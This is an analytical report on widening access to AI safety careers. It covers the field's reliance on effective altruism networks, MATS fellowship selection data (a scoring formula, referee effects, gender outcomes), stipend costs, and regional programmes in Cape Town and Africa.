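# Widening participation in AI safety careers beyond elite universities and effective altruism networks

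## How people enter AI safety work, and why the route is narrow

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how a model arrives at its answers, or look for training methods that make a model behave as intended. The rest of the field works on governance, which covers standards, regulation and advice to governments. "Alignment" usually refers to one technical problem within the field, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes as keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values.

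People disagree about what counts as AI safety. The simplest account includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this account fits poorly with how many researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. The definition matters for recruitment because a specialist in algorithmic fairness is already an AI safety researcher on the simple account, but often an outsider in practice.

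AI safety jobs call for a range of skills besides research. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Research skills appeared in 43% of them, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and information security in 19%, and some vacancies listed more than one of these.

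Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its early causes included malaria nets and deworming, and it has long funded AI safety. Its influence varies greatly between fields. In the forum debate *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one commenter estimated that EA donors spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when development assistance for health alone came to nearly $70 billion. AI safety had no older, larger establishment of this kind, and another commenter wrote that the field "grew up inside EA".

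### A field built outside universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many prominent researchers say his writing led them to join the field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later introduced the subject to other academics, most of whom considered it fringe until recently. This history comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also begins its history with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's course.

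Universities also could not pay for the computing power needed to work on the largest models, and the companies that owned those models gave outsiders limited access. Peer review took months, while results went out of date quickly. So the research came to be based in AI companies and non-profit organisations, and researchers began publishing on preprint servers and on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people worried about AI.

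The field remained small for a long time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them in technical work. It counted staff at organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool. Commenters objected that this method misses many academics and Chinese groups, and one from Russell's centre at Berkeley called the centre's figure a major undercount. The estimates cover the organised core of the field better than the field as a whole.

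Much of the core of the field depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and has close ties to EA. By Transformer's count, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Its capacity-building team funds efforts to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks and now concentrates on AI. Asya, who works on that team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that it gave away over $150 million in 2025 and that its biggest grantees include MATS (a large research fellowship), the course provider BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, the Berkeley research centre Constellation and many university groups. A newcomer could take an introductory course, get career advice and complete a fellowship entirely through these grantees.

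The funding base may be widening a little. Coefficient Giving reports that in 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer, more than double the previous amount. That total covers all its causes, not just AI safety. Coefficient Giving also has ties to the sources of much of the evidence about the field. It is Transformer's primary funder, as the article discloses, and it supports MATS, whose interviews with employers appear below. Transformer's article still sharply criticizes the network that Coefficient Giving funds.

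The field is also geographically concentrated. Transformer places it mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings and mix socially, though the article gives no head count by city. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the hiring evidence from spring 2026, notes that people in American policy will usually need to spend long periods in Washington, and people in EU policy in Brussels. Some posts also require citizenship or a security clearance. Most of the 386 public-sector vacancies that Zurek identified were in the United States and Britain, and 215 were at the UK AI Security Institute.

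### The community as Ahmed and colleagues found it

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied how this network held together. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a research field grows. The authors treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They support this with an analysis of four "core sites", activities through which the community grows and produces knowledge.

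A notice from Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where the authors worked together, lists the four activities they examined. The first is online community-building, through career advice and web forums. Someone with a general wish to do good can find people to talk to and a list of suitable jobs. Forums can also be selective about whom they admit. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and Transformer reports that a professional job in alignment is not enough to get in.

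Forecasting is another of the four activities. Members estimate when AI will reach given levels of ability, and a short estimate changes how they work. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to spend months on a journal article. The community also writes research papers, which spread its vocabulary and the problems it works on as well as its results. Prize competitions, the last of the four, offer money to anyone who will work on questions the community cares about. According to the paper, these activities reinforce one another, and members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

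In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into EA causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed wanted to know how outsiders came into a tight-knit group. Grants brought in some computer science professors, who were released from a term's teaching and thought of the money as ordinary research funding. The community drew in others, and Ahmed kept meeting people who liked it but rejected some of the ideas.

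This kind of analysis can show how ties form, but not what share of recruits arrived through each activity. It also describes the field as it was around 2022 and 2023. The Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange, governments have since become substantial employers, and the number of workers has almost tripled by the estimate above. The channels have lasted, and fellowships have grown large alongside them.

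### From reading group to job

Newcomers now usually start by taking an introductory course or joining a student group. They then win a place on a fellowship, a fixed-term programme (often about three months) in which each participant does a research project under a mentor. The mentor then gives them a reference, which helps them get a job.

Asya describes several cases. A Harvard student called Adam joined the reading group of the university's AI safety society, made most of his close friends there, and met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He then did MATS at Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, took time off from his studies, and stayed on to work there. Marius Hobbhahn's path was longer, and began when someone handed him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took a machine-learning degree and started a doctorate, doing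 safety research on the side with a grant from an EA fund. In 2023 he paused the doctorate for MATS, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Asya chose these cases from people whose work she admires, so they illustrate the route but don't show how common it is. In 2023, her team ran a broader survey, asking 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), EA conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named an online introductory course, though both were young at the time. The survey left out people who tried to enter the field and failed, and people who never heard of it, and the team ran it partly to evaluate its own grants.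 It is decent evidence that groups and career advice influenced the people who got in, but it provides very little evidence about who else might have entered another way.

Fellowships have since become the default route into the field for researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, about twice the estimated full-time workforce of 2025. The comparison is rough, since the workforce figure is probably too low and some people do more than one fellowship, but the field evidently cannot employ everyone it trains unless it grows very fast.

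Selection at this scale is also noisy. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict later performance only moderately well. The same review concludes that programmes probably lose promising people for fairly random reasons. Many programmes still take fewer participants than they have room for.

People who are not researchers face a different difficulty, because fellowships select strongly for research skill and few programmes train the managers, operations staff and organisers the field also needs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes personal connections as the most promising way for these generalists to get a first job. Advertised posts can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Zurek adds that employers fill many posts in closed rounds, which people outside the network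 may never hear about.

### Why employers rely on people they know

The clearest explanation of these habits comes from John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs MATS. Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025.

A shortage of supervision narrows the route into AI safety work. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance falls, and extra funding does not help much when senior people's time is scarce. An organisation with too few supervisors cannot support a new hire who needs constant help, so it looks for strong evidence that candidates can work almost alone from the start.

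A CV or an interview gives little evidence of that kind, but working with someone for several months gives a lot. A manager who hasn't worked with a candidate can ask a colleague whose judgement has proved sound. Teichman's interviewees valued such knowledge above credentials and even publications. Ordinary academic references carried little weight; one complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small research team, told Transformer that he could simply message people he knew, whereas he had to vet strangers.

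Newcomers without contacts therefore seem to be at a disadvantage even when they are just as able. This is an inference, because MATS Research reports that the shortage of supervisors keeps promising candidates out but does not examine which ones. The disadvantage can arise without any wish to exclude. Even a manager with no preference for EA members would recruit mainly from people whom the existing community knows or can vouch for (insular recruiting) if the trusted referees all belonged to one network.

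A fellowship can break this circle by giving a stranger a mentor who can vouch for them. But applicants must first compete for a place, and those who are rejected miss out on both the training and the reference. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let an organisation look at four or five times as many candidates. Others wanted fellowship mentors to write standardised evaluations. The trials look more useful to outsiders, who could show good work without already having a sponsor, while the evaluations would help people who have won a fellowship place.

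Interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand within two to five years for junior technical execution roles, in which beginners run experiments or write code to someone else's plan. They found that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. Employers would then put even more weight on judgement about which research is worth doing, which beginners have traditionally developed in those junior roles.

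This account synthesises interview impressions and is not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, held fewer interviews about governance, and has an interest in the finding that fellowships are crucial to hiring. Some large organisations did not fit the pattern, as they had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. The shortage of senior people is the best-supported part of the account, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research by BlueDot Impact confirmed the need for them.

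### Four meanings of "diversity"

Proposals to widen the route often promise diversity, which can mean several things, including geography (where people come from and where they can work) and demographic background (such as sex, ethnicity and social class). In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one commenter feared that steering more EA members towards AI would bring in mostly men with science and engineering degrees. The commenter based this on the make-up of those subjects, not on a count of recruits.

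Discipline means a person's training and methods. Among the vacancies Zurek analysed, only 1.2% called for legal skills, against 21% for software engineering. Outlook means what people believe about AI and its dangers, and how far they accept EA's priorities. Employers ask about outlook when they ask about "value alignment", meaning how far a recruit shares the organisation's aims. This is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems.

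A programme can widen participation in one respect without widening it in others. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, entered the field while doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, outside the usual cities and outside computer science. But he had read LessWrong at school, helped to run his university's EA group and turned to AI risk after reading *The Precipice*, a book by an EA philosopher. His arrival added to the field's range of places and disciplines, but rather little to its range of outlook. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes a workshop that did roughly the reverse. The workshop brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability, several of whom disputed the field's basic concepts, but it met at Stanford, an elite university in the Bay Area.

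## What one large fellowship's application data show

How fellowships select applicants strongly affects who enters the field. The most detailed figures on this are for MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). Its summer 2026 programme (cohort 10.0) had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS told applicants that they needed no previous AI safety experience, and when advertising the next cohort, MATS (2026) wrote that it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". Its advice page is less encouraging to outsiders. There, MATS says that it selects only about 4–7% of applicants, that the strongest show "clear mission alignment" and credible references, and that readers should get to know the AI alignment community.

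The best evidence on what happens in practice is a website of 31 statistical analyses that apparently comes from MATS (2026). It is dated 10 May 2026 and covers cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. It calls for some caution because it names no author, is separate from MATS's own site, and does not appear to have drawn any public comment from MATS. Error logs at the end of some pages suggest that software wrote at least part of it. Whoever made it seems to have had MATS's internal records, and its totals agree with MATS's published figures for cohort size and acceptance rate.

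Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says the share of applicants with doctorates shrank, but its table shows an increase from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in cohort 9.0. The tables are more reliable, since most of their counts add up.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS divides its fellows into streams, which are project groups led by one or more mentors. In earlier cohorts, the streams did most of the reviewing. For cohort 10.0, MATS added a central review before the streams' own and used a large language model to grade applications.

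MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied. An AI model first screened out only those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. It then graded the remaining applications against a rubric, and 804 people went through to the last stage. They chose the streams they wanted to join, and each stream reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones it would accept. The streams ranked 189 people in total, of whom MATS made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. The rubric grading had removed 1,187 people, almost twice as many as the streams later turned down, usually before any mentor had looked at their applications.

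Most applicants (1,683) chose the empirical track, for research based on experiments. For this track, MATS combined the grades into one composite score:

Composite = 0.50 RS + 0.35 TE + 0.15 SS

RS stands for research skills, TE for technical execution and SS for soft skills. Technical execution is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Before adding the parts together, MATS multiplies RS by a relevance multiplier based on how well the applicant's experience matches the streams they applied to. The multiplier is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

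An applicant might score 80 for research skills, 70 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills, on an assumed scale of 0 to 100. With direct experience, the composite is 40 + 24.5 + 10.5 = 75. With distant experience, the research part falls to 24 and the composite to 59. Perfect marks for technical execution and soft skills would raise that only to 74. The real composite runs from 0 to 4, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, so the equivalents of 75 and 59 would be 3.0 and 2.36. A drop of that size can matter a good deal, since streams ranked 29% of the empirical applicants whose composite scores were in the top fifth, but only 8% of those in the next fifth.

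The multiplier works against people from other disciplines, but it doesn't measure social ties. A machine-learning researcher who has never met anyone from EA can get full credit, while a philosopher with years on LessWrong may not. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* explains that MATS chose the weights by judgement. MATS later found that different multipliers would barely have improved predictions of which applicants the streams ranked. That is a weak defence of the multipliers, because if mentors prefer applicants with closely matching experience, a formula with the same preference will predict their choices well, whether or not those applicants go on to do better research.

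Some applicants advanced without passing the formula. Neel Nanda, who mentors work on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers), runs a separate selection process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of Nanda's trainees failed the central grading, and eight of them were still ranked. MATS also advanced 14 people because of their coding-test results. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that the formula rejects some people whom mentors want, and that prior training with a mentor can make up for a poor score.

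### Signs of being an insider

The application form also collected several signs of how engaged applicants already were with AI safety. For one question, applicants ordered a list of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 3.8% of applicants whose scores were in the bottom fifth and 15.1% of those whose scores were in the top fifth, and that the share rose with each fifth.

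This is the clearest hint in the data that selection favours a particular outlook. But the score could also reflect knowledge, since someone who has read a lot about AI risk may know the expected order without agreeing with it. The figures also don't show that mentors saw the score or acted on it. Low scorers were less likely to reach the streams at all, and MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the score to the composite improved predictions only slightly, and chance could explain the gain.

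Applicants could name up to two referees, and an AI tool sorted these by type. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of everyone else, the largest gap for any type of referee. This slightly exaggerates the advantage, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no classified referee, many of whom never got far enough to give one. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, which still leaves a gap of more than ten percentage points.

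Other referees made less difference. Streams ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee in academic AI research, compared with 7.1% of those without one. For government referees, the figures were 12.2% and 8.3%, although the accompanying text wrongly describes these referees as a disadvantage. Streams ranked only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI.

Mentors, like the employers in Teichman's interviews, may have good reasons to rely on a referee they know. The figures can't show whether mentors are using good information or simply favoring people already inside the network.

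The number of past AI safety activities applicants listed had almost no connection with whether they were ranked. MATS measures this with a statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. A coin toss would give 0.5, and the count of activities gave 0.525. Someone who takes many courses to catch up with insiders may therefore gain little. However, the count treats a year of serious research and a short reading group alike, so this result doesn't prove that the courses are useless.

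People who had applied to MATS before did better than first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Practice with the form might help, but people who came close the first time are also probably more likely to reapply, and some will have improved since.

### Women and men

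MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares how many men and how many women the mentors judged good enough to take. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, it uses a proxy for the mentors' judgment.

| Cohort | Women as a share of those reporting gender | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9.0 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
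| 10.0 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Women did better than men in two cohorts and worse in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. In cohort 10.0, the interval was 4.9% to 9.8% for women and 6.7% to 10.2% for men. The gender figures include only 1,373 of that cohort's applicants, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily go undetected. Still, the shortage of women among MATS fellows seems to arise mostly before anyone applies.

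The same analysis covers race, but small groups and missing answers make those results hard to use. It does not compare applicants by university, country or social class, so it can't show whether graduates of elite universities have an advantage. MATS (2026) reports that roughly half of its fellows are international, but without the share of applicants who are international, that doesn't show whether people from abroad find it harder to get in.

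### Do the same signals predict good work?

Predicting whom mentors will choose is different from predicting who will do well. The main evidence on performance is mentors' ratings of their fellows' domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, which MATS averages into one score on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. Cohort 10.0 had no ratings yet when the analyses came out, so the evidence comes from earlier cohorts.

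The coding test predicted admission fairly well but did not help identify the fellows whose work mentors thought best. MATS used a commercial assessment from CodeSignal in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78 for predicting admission from the test results. Among the fellows whom mentors later rated, the correlations between test result and rating were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

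Other parts of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the available features together explained 8% of the variance in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0. Explained variance is the share of the differences between fellows' ratings that a statistical model can account for. (The website's overview puts this at no more than about 25%, which contradicts its own figures.) Cohort 7.0, which had the lowest figure, was the only one without central review scores. All three figures are probably too high, because MATS fitted each model to only 55 to 67 fellows and seems to have tested it on those same fellows. Much of the remaining variation may come from the project and how well the mentor and fellow get on.

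The reviewers' score for publication record was the most consistent predictor. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* links it both to mentors' ratings and to papers published after the fellowship. An outsider can have a good publication record without knowing anyone in AI safety, although access to research positions is also uneven.

Only cohort 9.0 has data on both referees and mentor ratings. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54, a small difference between small groups. The gap was wider for fellows with a referee in academic AI research, who averaged 7.18 against 7.67 for the rest, even though streams in cohort 10.0 ranked applicants with such referees more often than other applicants.

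MATS then found that knowing about the AI safety referee added nothing to the central review scores. Its model of 59 fellows explained 18.3% of the variance with or without that information. The central reviewers may have already picked up the same information, since they scored applicants partly on "AI safety motivation".

Even so, the overview recommends pointing out to the next cohort's reviewers which referees work in AI safety, mainly because having such a referee predicts whether the streams rank an applicant. If the streams favour insiders for poor reasons, the change would reinforce that bias.

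### What the ratings can and cannot tell

Only admitted applicants receive ratings, which can hide the value of a signal. Suppose MATS admits people who are either excellent coders or unusually original. The weak coders among its fellows will then all be original, and coding will look unimportant within the group even if it would help sort the whole applicant pool. That the coding test predicted ratings poorly is therefore a reason to doubt it, but doesn't prove it is worthless.

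The same problem affects the comparison of referees. Applicants who got in without a trusted reference probably impressed the mentors in some other way, so those who received ratings aren't typical of all applicants without one. If mentors had held these applicants to a much higher standard, the ones admitted might be expected to outscore those with trusted references. They didn't, which is weak evidence that mentors weren't applying such a standard.

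The ratings are not neutral, so part of the insiders' lead of a third of a point could come from the way MATS defines good performance. Two of the four dimensions are AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, so a fellow who did excellent research but knew little of the field's literature, or disagreed with its priorities, would lose marks. The referee comparison used only the combined score, but comparing research execution separately might not remove the problem. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation across the four dimensions, probably because a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects every rating.

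An outside test would avoid some of this. One group of streams gave applicants a take-home task designed by Anthropic, and MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports almost no correlation between the composite and results on the task (0.05, among 87 people). But MATS had already filtered these applicants heavily, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true correlation could be modestly positive or negative.

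MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average ratings also stayed between about 7.0 and 7.5 from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0, although MATS had begun to centralise its reviews by then. Selection may not have improved, or mentors may judge each fellow against the others they have at the time.

A 2025 MATS survey of alumni gives some idea of what people lose when selection goes wrong. Of the 123 who replied, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had gained a reference from their mentor. The respondents were probably more successful than most, but their answers fit what employers say they look for.

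MATS has since changed the process again. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it gave applicants a 20-minute reasoning test that needs no special preparation, and it contacts referees only for selected candidates who have passed the first stage. Applicants who reach the empirical work test still take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, and mentors still rank the people they want. The reasoning test could help able people with no record in the field, but this cohort can't be rated until the fellows have started work.

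## Stipends, regional fellowships and targeted outreach

Someone who could pass MATS's selection may still be unable to take part because they can't go three months without a salary, pay for flights and a room in an expensive city, or get a visa. Others don't know anyone who could mentor or recommend them, and some never hear that such programmes exist.

Organisers have tried a different remedy for each barrier. Stipends replace lost income, and free housing and flights cover the cost of moving. Some programmes help with visas, while others run remotely or in countries that are easier for many people to enter. Mentors give newcomers contacts. Hackathons, university partnerships and social media posts reach people who have never visited an EA website.

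### What it costs to join

A simple sum describes the financial barrier:

Net cost = forgone pay + extra living costs + travel + visa costs − stipend − benefits in kind

Extra living costs are those a person would not have had at home, such as rent on a second room. Benefits in kind are things the programme provides directly, usually housing and flights.

A hypothetical engineer who earns $2,500 a month and takes three months' unpaid leave for a fellowship in Cape Town would lose $7,500 in pay. Housing would cost $2,000, flights $1,000, and the visa and paperwork $200, bringing the total to $10,700. The housing and flight figures roughly match a budget that a real Cape Town fellowship published on Manifund, a crowdfunding website. If the programme pays $3,000 a month and provides the housing and flights, its support is worth $12,000, and the engineer ends up $1,300 better off. An engineer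 who earns $8,000 a month would end up $15,200 worse off on the same terms.

A modest stipend can open a fellowship to students and to people on low or moderate salaries. It helps well-paid mid-career people much less, and they are often the experienced recruits employers say they lack.

The sum also leaves out what happens afterwards. If the first engineer had resigned instead of taking leave, two months of job-hunting would have cost another $5,000 and cancelled the gain. People with savings can take that risk more easily. Part-time remote programmes avoid it because participants keep their jobs, but they take up evenings and weekends.

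### What the fellowships offer

MATS offers its winter 2027 cohort $19,200 and free housing and food, and covers travel and the cost of a J-1 visa (an American visa for exchange visitors) for those who need one. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months. OpenAI (2026) promises a monthly stipend for its new Safety Fellowship but does not give the amount in its announcement. The Astra fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month (Constellation, *Astra Fellowship*).

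Two newer programmes outside the United States and Britain offer monthly stipends. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* lists 5,000 Singapore dollars, and the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) lists $3,000 for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship.

| Fellowship | Length | Stipend per month (US$) | Housing and travel | Visas and location |
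|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 3 months | 6,400 | Both covered | Covers J-1 visa |
| Anthropic | 4 months | 16,700 | Not listed | No visa sponsorship; remote work possible within the US, UK or Canada |
| OpenAI | Nearly 5 months | Not announced | Not listed | Berkeley or remote; eligibility rules on the application form |
| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months | 8,400 | Not listed | Berkeley; guidance on visas |
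| Singapore (SASH) | 11 weeks | About 3,900 | Both covered | Fellows must move to Singapore |
| Cape Town (University of Cape Town) | 3 months | 3,000 | Both covered | Fellows must come to Cape Town; no visa sponsorship |

The MATS figure assumes a three-month programme, and the Singapore figure assumes an exchange rate of 0.78 US dollars per Singapore dollar. Scholars World, a scholarship-listing site, says OpenAI's stipend is $3,850 a week and includes visa support, but OpenAI's announcement confirms neither.

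Stipends alone are a poor guide to which offer is best. MATS's free housing probably makes up much of the difference between its stipend and Astra's, because rents in Berkeley are high. Similarly, $3,000 buys much more in Cape Town than in London.

Anthropic's offer is the most generous of those with a published amount, but it is closed to most of the world. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, fellows needed an existing right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and had to be in that country during the programme, so they could not take part remotely from elsewhere. Anthropic does sponsor visas for many full-time staff, and more than 40% of fellows in its earlier cohorts received full-time job offers. So there are probably people whom Anthropic would sponsor as employees but who cannot use the fellowship to show that they should be hired.

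### The Cape Town fellowship

The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together, and the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, ran the programme, and the foundation provided funding and oversaw the research. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was a partner, along with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, and the cloud company Lambda supplied computing power.

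In their appeal on Manifund, the organisers estimated the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of this, accommodation 10% and research managers' salaries 9%. They then had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, because a larger group would give each person more contacts. They eventually took ten.

More than 1,000 people applied to the Cape Town programme, and about 1% got in. MATS, a large programme in the established hubs, selects about 4–7% of its applicants, so an applicant's chances were, on average, much worse in Cape Town. This doesn't prove that Cape Town set a higher standard, because an acceptance rate depends partly on how many weak applications a programme attracts.

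Outreach may have increased the number of applicants. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship offered $200 to anyone who referred a candidate it later accepted. This could spread word of the programme beyond the organisers' own contacts, though candidates still have to know someone who has heard of it. The organisers told donors that their applicants included people from Oxford, Stanford and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

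The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The foundation doesn't say how many came from each country, but if each fellow is counted under only one, at most three were from South Africa and at most four from Africa as a whole. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing on an EA opportunities board, had promised that at least 30% of fellows would be from South Africa, which would have required at least three of the ten.

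The organisers chose this mix deliberately, to give Africans a way into the field and to give researchers from elsewhere an alternative to countries with restrictive visa rules. Both aims are reasonable, but with only ten places they compete. Regional programmes can recruit globally and reject a larger share of applicants than MATS does, so a programme's location is a poor guide to whom it serves.

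The fellows' mentors included researchers at Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. Omer Abead presented a benchmark that measures how well agents judge when to share private information. Akash Kundu studied how cooperation can arise between similar agents. More than 80 guests attended the closing event.

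Leo Hyams, who directs AI Safety South Africa, said the fellowship had shown it could "produce phenomenal outcomes". The foundation's June 2026 announcement, which links to a fuller impact report, describes research projects but gives no figures on the fellows' later jobs, though two months would have been too soon to learn much about careers.

A second fellowship began in the city in November 2026. PIBBSS planned to take about 20 people for roughly three months, again with a stipend of $3,000 a month, housing, a return flight and visa support letters. The fellowship is open to applicants from every country and is mainly for people with doctorates or similar research experience. Its announcement includes no minimum share of South Africans, so the programme may do more to bring in people from other disciplines than to bring in African newcomers.

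### Programmes for Africans and for the Black diaspora

The ILINA Program is open only to Africans. Its 2024 call for applicants offered a seminar, in Nairobi or online, and $3,500 for fellows who went on to do a research project. By 2026, the fellowship was remote with occasional in-person meetings, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, another listing on the EA board. Fellows attended weekly seminars from April to June, then worked at least 20 hours a week on a project in AI governance or technical safety from August to November.

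Fellows received $5,000, or at most about $14 an hour for the project phase. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the organisers ask for funding to raise this to $12,000 and pay for conference travel, to bring their terms closer to those of other fellowships. Because the fellowship is remote, fellows don't need a visa or a second home, but lost income is still a problem for anyone who could earn more elsewhere.

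ILINA reports that its alumni have gone on to work at leading governance organisations and to join programmes such as the research fellowship at GovAI, a British AI governance organisation. It does not give the number of these alumni in its 2024 call or its funding appeal.

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), which began in late 2025, recruits Black people wherever they live. Its reading group meets at two times, one convenient for the Americas and one for Africa. In its first appeal on Manifund, BASE said many of the researchers it had found were outside the usual EA and AI safety networks. More than 400 people filled in an interest form for its fellowship, and over 50 applied to be mentors.

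BASE planned four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of mentored research, at 20 hours a week. It budgeted $144,000 for 30 fellows, or $4,800 each ($20 an hour). The full launch would cost $350,950, and BASE said it would need at least $260,000 to run a reduced version.

BASE raised far less. Manifund's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, a later appeal, says that it had raised about $15,000 in 12 months but had still trained 20 fellows in its first cohort. Unless other money came in, BASE can't have paid them anything like the planned stipend. Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) lists mentoring, training and contacts among the benefits for the second cohort, but no stipend. That programme was due to run part-time and online for 13 weeks.

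In a later appeal, BASE asked for $50,000 to teach machine-learning skills to 40 people, including $8,800 for stipends, or $220 each. Anthropic pays its fellows that much for a little over two hours' work. BASE has therefore dealt with distance, visas and contacts much better than with lost income, mainly because it lacks funding.

Applicants still have to pass a review, a coding or work test, and selection by a mentor. MATS selects people in a similar way, and several people link it to BASE. Lawrence Wagner, who founded BASE, used to be a research manager at MATS. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, advises BASE and gave it $10,000. According to HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, Kidd also advises the Singapore programme. These links could help newcomers get the trusted references that were associated with better results in MATS's own selection. They also mean the newer programmes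 mostly extend the existing network to more people, and so may do less to change its outlook.

Before it started, BASE aimed for at least 60% of fellows to move on to jobs, internships or further fellowships. Its later appeal reports how many people it trained, but not how many finished or what they did next.

### Hackathons and short courses

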